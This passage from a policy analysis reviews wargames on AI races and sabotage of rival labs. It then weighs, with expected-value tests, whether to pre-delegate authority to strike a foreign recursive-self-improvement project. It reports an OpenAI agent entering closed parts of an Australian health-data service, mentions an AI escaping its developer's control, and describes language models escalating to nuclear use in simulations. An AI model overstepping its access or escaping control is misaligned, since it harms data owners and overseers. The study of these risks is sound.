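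Uncertainty didn't always make players cautious. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses. But they also listed steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and military communications. Such steps suit an automatic trigger much better than retaliation does, because officials can order them before they know whom to blame.

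The players also wanted a detailed response plan ready before any crisis. Their wish is sensible, but it is weak evidence, because one of RAND's three research questions was which plans the players thought needed writing.

Senior officials in Europe asked for something closer to a trigger. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by their own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could use.

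The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they could have been responding. Afterwards they wanted "pre-agreed escalation thresholds", meaning a rule for when an incident becomes a national crisis. Such a rule is far less dangerous than one for when to attack, because a false alarm would waste only an afternoon of ministers' time. A government worried about a foreign AI project achieving recursive self-improvement could adopt a similar rule, under which the head of government and senior advisers would automatically meet within a day if certain evidence appeared.

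The European officials also had trouble judging the model's risks because they depended for information on its developer, a company their own government had funded. Judging a rival's model would be harder, because the rival's laboratory would tell them nothing or lie.

### Sabotage in longer games

RAND's two-hour sessions end before participants learn whether their response worked. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race, runs for many more turns. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its research spending and up to two other actions without seeing the others' choices. The facilitator then decides what happens.

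*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players often split into an American bloc and a Chinese one. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Cyber espionage was widespread, and stealing model weights or algorithms was among the most common moves. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

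David Abecassis saw much the same in two other games, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In his essay for MIRI, he writes that the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and that both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game, though he acknowledged that his sample was limited.

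Abecassis calls the mutual sabotage stable, whereas Gruetzemacher and his co-authors became much more worried about a war over AI. Both could be right if rivals tolerate covert sabotage for most of the race and the losing side turns to open force only near the end. That would weaken an escalation ladder, because the lower rungs would become routine and lose their value as warnings.

But the finding that sabotage only delays AI may result from the rules as much as from the players' choices. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator judges how well an attack works, so a facilitator who thinks AI development is hard to stop will tend to produce games in which nobody stops it. These games are better evidence that players choose sabotage than that it fails to stop AI development.

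### Decisions at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame about a conventional military crisis in which both people and autonomous systems made decisions. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of those systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended.

The players therefore used automation as Schelling's theory of commitment would suggest, and it led to the kind of accident his theory of mutual fear would predict. RAND called the report exploratory, and one game can show only that this sequence is possible. The game also involved forces reacting directly to each other. A government deciding how to respond to months of foreign research would not face that speed unless it automated its own response.

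The case for automation is stronger in network defence. In April 2026 the US Army held an exercise with executives from 14 technology companies and staff from Cyber Command, set during a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, an enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, an Army cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether how much humans are involved should depend on the situation, with more risk acceptable in war than in peacetime. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the players also discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely. These processes would defend the Army's own computers, so a mistaken response would mostly harm the Army.

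An enemy can also try to use up the time a government has to decide. On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game in which members of Congress played the United States during a Taiwan crisis. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played Beijing. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and later targeted the software and data that planners use to schedule cargo. China benefited from the delay while American leaders worked out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking.

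A state starting an intelligence recursion might do something similar by staging another crisis to distract a rival's leaders. Pre-delegation would offer some protection, since a cyber commander could act while the cabinet was busy. But the commander would then be acting without the leaders' attention just when the leaders most needed to know how the two crises affected each other.

### Language models as players

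Researchers have also put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

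GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games. With one, it won six of eight and used the weapons in every game. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a decision window works like a deadline. A leader who believes that sabotage will stop working after a certain date is under the same kind of pressure, even if the date is only an analyst's guess.

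The simulation also had a small chance of accidentally replacing a model's chosen action with a harsher one, and it told only that model about the accident. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. An accident is much more dangerous when a country is already high on the escalation ladder, which is another reason to keep automatic responses on the lowest rungs.

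Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. If people behaved this way, threatening sabotage would be a poor way to make a rival stop its research.

Officials may well not behave as language models do in a simulated crisis. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. League and Dawson ran their own game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. An article in War on the Rocks also points out that the purpose of wargames is to study human judgement. Payne's results are most useful as a warning to governments that might ask a model for advice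 in a crisis, or let one operate a trigger.

### How much the exercises can prove

| Exercise | Players | Runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Policymakers and outside experts | 6 | Two hours for a problem that would last months |
| Robot Insurgency | 50, including 17 current or former officials | 4 | The designers chose the culprit |
| European exercises | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | 3 | A domestic emergency, with no rival state's project |
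| Intelligence Rising | Mostly students, researchers and AI specialists | 43 | The facilitators designed the game and wrote the study |
| Red Kraken | Members of Congress against an AI agent | 1 | Nobody knows whether Beijing would act like the agent |
| Payne's simulation | Three language models | 21 | No human players |

Few of these players had held the jobs they were playing. In Robot Insurgency, 11 of the 17 current or former officials took part in the same run, and nine of the 12 players in another run were junior analysts. Intelligence Rising recruited groups mostly by word of mouth, and its five conference games were all held at effective altruism events. Members of that movement tend to be unusually worried about AI. Facilitators completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the study depends on what three people remembered.

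The samples are also small. Even if all six Two Moonshots groups had made the same choice, that would be reasonably strong evidence only that more than about 60% of such groups would do the same. With four runs, the figure falls to about 47%.

Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which might make them more aggressive than real officials or more willing to try something interesting. Real leaders would have their own intelligence briefings, contact with allies and careers at stake. It is hard to say in which direction these differences bias the results, and the direction may vary between players.

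The time limit may be the worst problem with using these exercises to judge pre-delegation. The main argument for deciding in advance is that ordinary decisions take too long, but an exercise that gives players about an hour to advise the president can't show how long a real government would take. Players also can't wait for better intelligence.

### Testing pre-delegation directly

The most relevant finding comes from a nuclear wargame with 580 players. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used it to study how cyber weapons and weaknesses in nuclear command systems affected a crisis. Fear and uncertainty about these weaknesses gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did encourage them to delegate or automate nuclear decisions in advance. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who trusted their cyber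 weapons favoured more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

So people who fear losing control of their forces may choose pre-delegation without anyone suggesting it. A government that expected sabotage of its AI projects might do the same, and its rival would then have to worry about both the sabotage and the delegation. But the study treated pre-delegation as a result of the crisis and did not compare teams assigned to use it with teams assigned not to, so it doesn't show whether delegation improved or worsened decisions.

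Such an experiment is possible. In 2023 CSIS ran crisis games as a randomised trial that varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, its report on the games, found no observable effect on the players' strategies. A similar trial could give every team the same reports about a foreign laboratory, some describing real recursive self-improvement and others a false alarm. Half the teams would need the president's approval for any response, while in the other half a cyber commander would already have authority to act. The researchers would count mistaken attacks and missed breakthroughs, and measure how long each team took.

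The trial would need many more runs than most of these exercises have had. Suppose 10% of ordinary teams attacked after a false alarm, compared with 30% of teams with delegated authority. Researchers would need about 62 teams of each kind, all facing a false alarm, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only 20% of the teams with delegated authority attacked, they would need about 200 of each. With five players to a team, the smaller trial would need about 620 people, slightly more than Schneider and her colleagues recruited.

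## When is the time gained worth the added risk?

Until someone runs a trial of pre-delegation, officials can only guess how much more often it would stop a real breakthrough in time and how much more often it would lead to a mistaken attack. They can still work out how to weigh the two guesses against each other.

### A simple test

Let *b* be the yearly chance that a rival makes a real breakthrough, and *s* the added chance of stopping it in time because someone held authority in advance. *L* is the loss that stopping it would avert. Let *m* be the added yearly chance of mistaken or unauthorised action, and *C* the cost of that action. Advance authority is worth having if:

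*b* × *s* × *L* > *m* × *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *b* is 5%, *s* is 20% and *m* is 2%. The left side comes to 1% of *L* and the right side to 2% of *C*, so the loss averted must be more than twice the harm from a mistake. The threshold for acting on a single alarm applies only once an alarm has sounded, but a government that delegates authority also risks misuse in all the years without a breakthrough.

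Officials could easily overestimate *s* by confusing it with the chance that sabotage would work. A government without advance authority could still sabotage the project, but later. In the timetable used at the start, advance authority matters only if the decision window is between 72 and 100 days. If sabotage works half the time, an *s* of 20% requires a 40% chance that the window falls in that range, which seems far too high when estimates of the window run from weeks to years. A 10% chance is easier to believe, and it makes *s* 5%.

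| Assumption | *b* | *s* | *m* | *L* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 5% | 20% | 2% | 2 × *C* |
| The window is less likely to fall in the useful range | 5% | 5% | 2% | 8 × *C* |
| A breakthrough is more likely | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.5 × *C* |
| The response follows every alarm from one indicator | 5% | 20% | 22% | 22 × *C* |

The last row uses the earlier false-alarm rate of 2% a month and assumes that an ordinary discussion would have caught every false alarm.

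*L* also has to allow for retaliation, since China would probably retaliate for an attack on its laboratory whether the attack was justified or mistaken. If the breakthrough would do harm *B* and the retaliation harm *R*, then *L* is *B* − *R* and *C* is roughly *R*. With the original figures, *L* > 2*C* becomes *B* > 3*R*, so the breakthrough would have to be more than three times as harmful as the retaliation. The threshold would be higher still if China also retaliated for failed attacks.

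The test leaves out how the rival reacts to the arrangement itself. A threat the rival knows about might lower *b*, but fear of a misfire might also lead the rival to launch an attack it otherwise would not have.

### Which responses pass

The time gained and the added risk both depend on what the government would do. The entries below are rough judgements that compare advance approval with an ordinary decision, assuming the government has already prepared each response.

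| Response | Time saved | Can the government undo it? | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency meeting and consultation with allies | Hours to days | Yes | A wasted afternoon, or a leak that alarms the rival |
| More intelligence collection | Days | Mostly, unless the rival discovers it | A lost source or a diplomatic row |
| Economic measures such as export restrictions | Weeks | On paper, though trade recovers slowly | Lost business and counter-restrictions |
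| Reversible cyber disruption | Days to weeks | The technical effect, but not the rival's reaction | Lost access and possible retaliation |
| Physical attack | Weeks, nearly all of it debate | No | Deaths, and possibly a war between nuclear powers |

Meetings pass the test under almost any assumptions. A rule could convene ministers whenever any one of five independent indicators gave an alarm. At the earlier error rates, it would call about one needless meeting a year and almost never miss a real breakthrough. Using the same rule to order sabotage would be reckless, because it would give just as many false alarms.

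A government can easily lift an economic restriction, but it can't cancel the other side's response. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which also cut supplies to other countries. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to an appropriate level.

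Reversible cyber disruption is the hardest case. Washington might intend to slow a training run for a week and then stop, but Beijing would not know that. Suppose stopping the breakthrough is worth 10 units, a mistaken disruption does 2 units of harm and a mistaken physical attack does 20. With the original figures, delegating the disruption has an expected benefit of 0.10 units a year and an expected harm of 0.04, so it passes. If *s* is 5% instead of 20%, the benefit falls to 0.025 and it fails. Delegating a physical attack fails in either case because its expected harm is 0.40 units a year. It would fail even if bombing worked so much better than disruption that *s* doubled.

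Advance approval might save more time for a physical attack than for any other response, but only because officials would otherwise debate an attack the longest, and that debate is the main protection against a disastrous mistake.

### What safeguards cost

A government could lower *m* by requiring two independent confirmations before anyone acts, but it would then have to wait for the second piece of evidence. If that wait is 14 days, the delegated response in the original timetable needs 86 days instead of 72, leaving only 4 days to spare in a 90-day window.

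Suppose this rule cuts *m* from 2% to 0.5% and, because of the delay, *s* from 20% to 12%. The loss averted then has to exceed only about 0.8 times the cost of a mistake, instead of twice that cost. But the rule gives up 0.4% of *L* to save 1.5% of *C*, so a government that thought *L* was more than 3.75 times *C* would do better without it. Frightened officials can therefore justify dropping almost any safeguard by assuming a large enough *L*, so the head of government should set the rules before a crisis.

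Requiring two confirmations doesn't help if both rely on the same source, and AI makes a shared source easier to overlook. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a Chinese state television report, recounts a CNN story about US forces that prepared to board a merchant ship on the high seas because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer looked into the report and discovered that an analyst had produced it with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One more check caught the error, but a second analyst who gave the same documents to the same chatbot might have repeated it, and the report would then have appeared to have two sources. Two agencies that use the same AI model to translate intercepted messages have the same weakness.

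Two-person approval is much quicker and might take minutes or hours. If each official would wrongly approve an attack 20% of the time, and they judged independently, both would approve it only 4% of the time. If the second simply followed the first in half of all cases, both would approve it 12% of the time. Officials who share a theory can also agree without deferring to each other. Predd and colleagues report, for example, that players who expected a first-mover advantage tended to favour bypassing normal procedures. The second official should therefore come from outside the agency that wants to act and should see the original evidence. A coded lock could prevent action without both approvals.

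Setting an expiry date on pre-delegated authority does not slow the response while the authority lasts. Eisenhower's commanders lost their authority once they could reach the president. Under an AI arrangement, the president would normally be reachable throughout, so the authority would need to end on a set date instead. But renewal can become a formality, or the authority can lapse in the middle of a crisis. Officials may also feel pressure to act just before their authority expires, on evidence they would have considered too weak a few days earlier. The head of government could reduce this pressure by deciding on renewal several weeks early and by making clear that ordinary approval would still be available after the authority expires.

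Automatic steps that only alert people or convene them save time without committing anyone to an attack. Their main weakness is that people take them less seriously after repeated false alarms. After a dozen, ministers will send deputies who may have no power to decide. A meeting can also create pressure to act, since nobody wants to have done nothing about a real warning. If a rival notices the sudden meeting, or the precautions that laboratories take after an alert, it may raise its own alarm.

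A government can recall an operation in time only if there is a delay between the order and the damage. It could build one in, for instance by requiring 24 hours between a commander's order and any effect, and telling the head of government when the order is given. A day is a small loss when the window for acting lasts months. But recall fails if the message doesn't arrive, if someone decides the matter is too minor to report, or if the operation does its damage early. The option of recall may also tempt the commander to act on weaker evidence, expecting someone above to stop a mistake.

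### Asking the rival

A direct line lets a government ask about a suspicious event before responding to it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one for AI incidents. Some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Moscow and Washington opened it in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. According to ABC News, the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

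陈 reports that Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television he understood the AI channel to be operating already. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents the governments should report or what either should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, unless the governments agree on these points, one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

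The channel could help most with accidents and misplaced blame. If a Chinese training run failed for unknown reasons, Beijing could ask whether Washington was responsible before retaliating. Asking might delay its response by a day, but a truthful answer could prevent a conflict.

The government being asked may not know the answer, though. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into closed parts of an Australian government health-data service. OpenAI noticed only in August and told Australia on 10 September, according to 陈. For about two months, even an honest American official could not have explained what had happened.

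The channel would help much less with an intelligence recursion, because a recursion that went according to plan would not be an incident. A rival would deny running one in secret whether or not it was, so a denial would not change the probability, which was 31% in the earlier example. Officials would learn something only from evidence that a guilty rival could not easily provide, such as an immediate visit to the laboratory. Asking also reveals the suspicion to the rival, which may expose an intelligence source and give the laboratory time to hide its work.

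Some experts want the two governments to agree on more than notification. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a crisis management mechanism in which the two governments would define red lines together. Each government would be less likely to misread a red line it had helped write than one the other had announced alone.

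### Surviving a rival's lead

Safeguards use up some of the time that advance authority saves. A government could instead try to reduce its need for speed. During the Cold War, nuclear forces that could ride out an attack did not have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller draw on that history in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster whichever way the AI race goes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

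The strategy lowers *L* in the test. If the United States could live with a Chinese breakthrough for a year while it caught up, stopping that breakthrough quickly would be worth less. If *L* fell from four times *C* to equal *C*, advance authority would no longer pass the test with the original figures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

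Resilience is expensive. In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a government pays for most defences before it knows whether it will need them, and that a rival can attack whatever is left unprotected. Private companies may also resist duplicating or dispersing their equipment. According to an anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), the Rideout paper proposes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The post says new agencies are unlikely to make the government any faster. This is plausible, since a new agency is one more body to consult.

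Timing is a bigger difficulty. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect artificial general intelligence before the 2030s, and that countries would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. That schedule leaves time to strengthen power supplies and build spare capacity, but if the November 2026 forecasts are right, there may be only a year or so.

Resilience may also be useless against a decisive advantage. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. He thinks superintelligence would probably let a country destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they could be used. If so, a country with well-protected data centres would still lose because its armed forces would be outdated.

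Fearon's account of hidden submarines and mobile launchers gives good reason to doubt that such an attack could be reliable. Aschenbrenner also accepts that unknown frictions could slow things down, and expects the older armed forces to be outclassed within "a matter of years". A country could use some of those years to develop countermeasures, but if it fell further behind each month, it might develop them too late. Nobody can test in advance which view is right. The Rideout strategy is a sensible precaution only if advantages build up slowly.

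### Mutual restraint

Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". Under it, countries would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities so that other countries don't expect it to subjugate them. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and prepare its whole society for AI-related attacks and accidents. That preparation would include better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice at running essential services when some systems have failed.

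He makes society-wide resilience central because he expects a series of separate dangers rather than one sudden shift in power. Terrorists might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might escape its developer's control. Sabotaging China's laboratories would do nothing about most of these dangers. He also wants each country to keep many secure ways to retaliate, so that neither could expect to attack the other's AI industry without reprisal.

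All this depends on progress being gradual and uneven, and Mazarr accepts that a single clear threshold could change leaders' calculations. The November forecasts of very rapid progress make such a threshold easier to imagine. If one appeared, a government that had relied on restraint might be bound by its promise and have no response ready. A promise alone would also not hold in Root's prisoner's dilemma.

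Parts of the proposal also conflict with each other. Mueller warns that foreign governments believe actions over words, and that racing hard makes them more difficult to reassure. Beijing could see American investment meant to avoid falling behind as an attempt to get decisively ahead.

A government that has promised not to pre-empt could technically still have a secret contingency plan for doing so, because it might never use the plan. Pre-delegating authority to attack would be incompatible with the promise, because an officer would already have permission to break it.

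### Buying warning time with inspections

Verification shortens the time needed to detect a breakthrough. Suppose inspectors cut it from 40 days to 10 in the original timetable. The response would then be complete in 70 days with an ordinary decision, two days sooner than with a delegated decision and no inspectors, and nobody would need new authority. Adding delegation to inspections would help only if the window was between 42 and 70 days. Inspectors could also lower the false-alarm rate, and if the rival expelled them, that would itself be a warning.

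The main objection is that states may never agree to let inspectors see enough. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons programmes need distinctive facilities that inspectors can watch without learning much else, but civilian and military AI often run on the same chips and do the same things. An inspector who could rule out forbidden work would therefore also see commercial and military secrets. That access would help spies and anyone choosing targets for sabotage.

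Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. The distinction could make weapons easier to monitor, but a recursion might happen entirely inside a civilian laboratory, with no military system to mark.

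The current US–China talks are also not close to an agreement on inspections. Brookings argues against treating them as a negotiation over limits on AI development. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. An agreement to inspect only the largest data centres would expose fewer secrets than a general right to visit laboratories. It could still give earlier warning of recursive self-improvement that needed thousands of AI systems doing research at once, provided the rival had declared the data centre they ran in.
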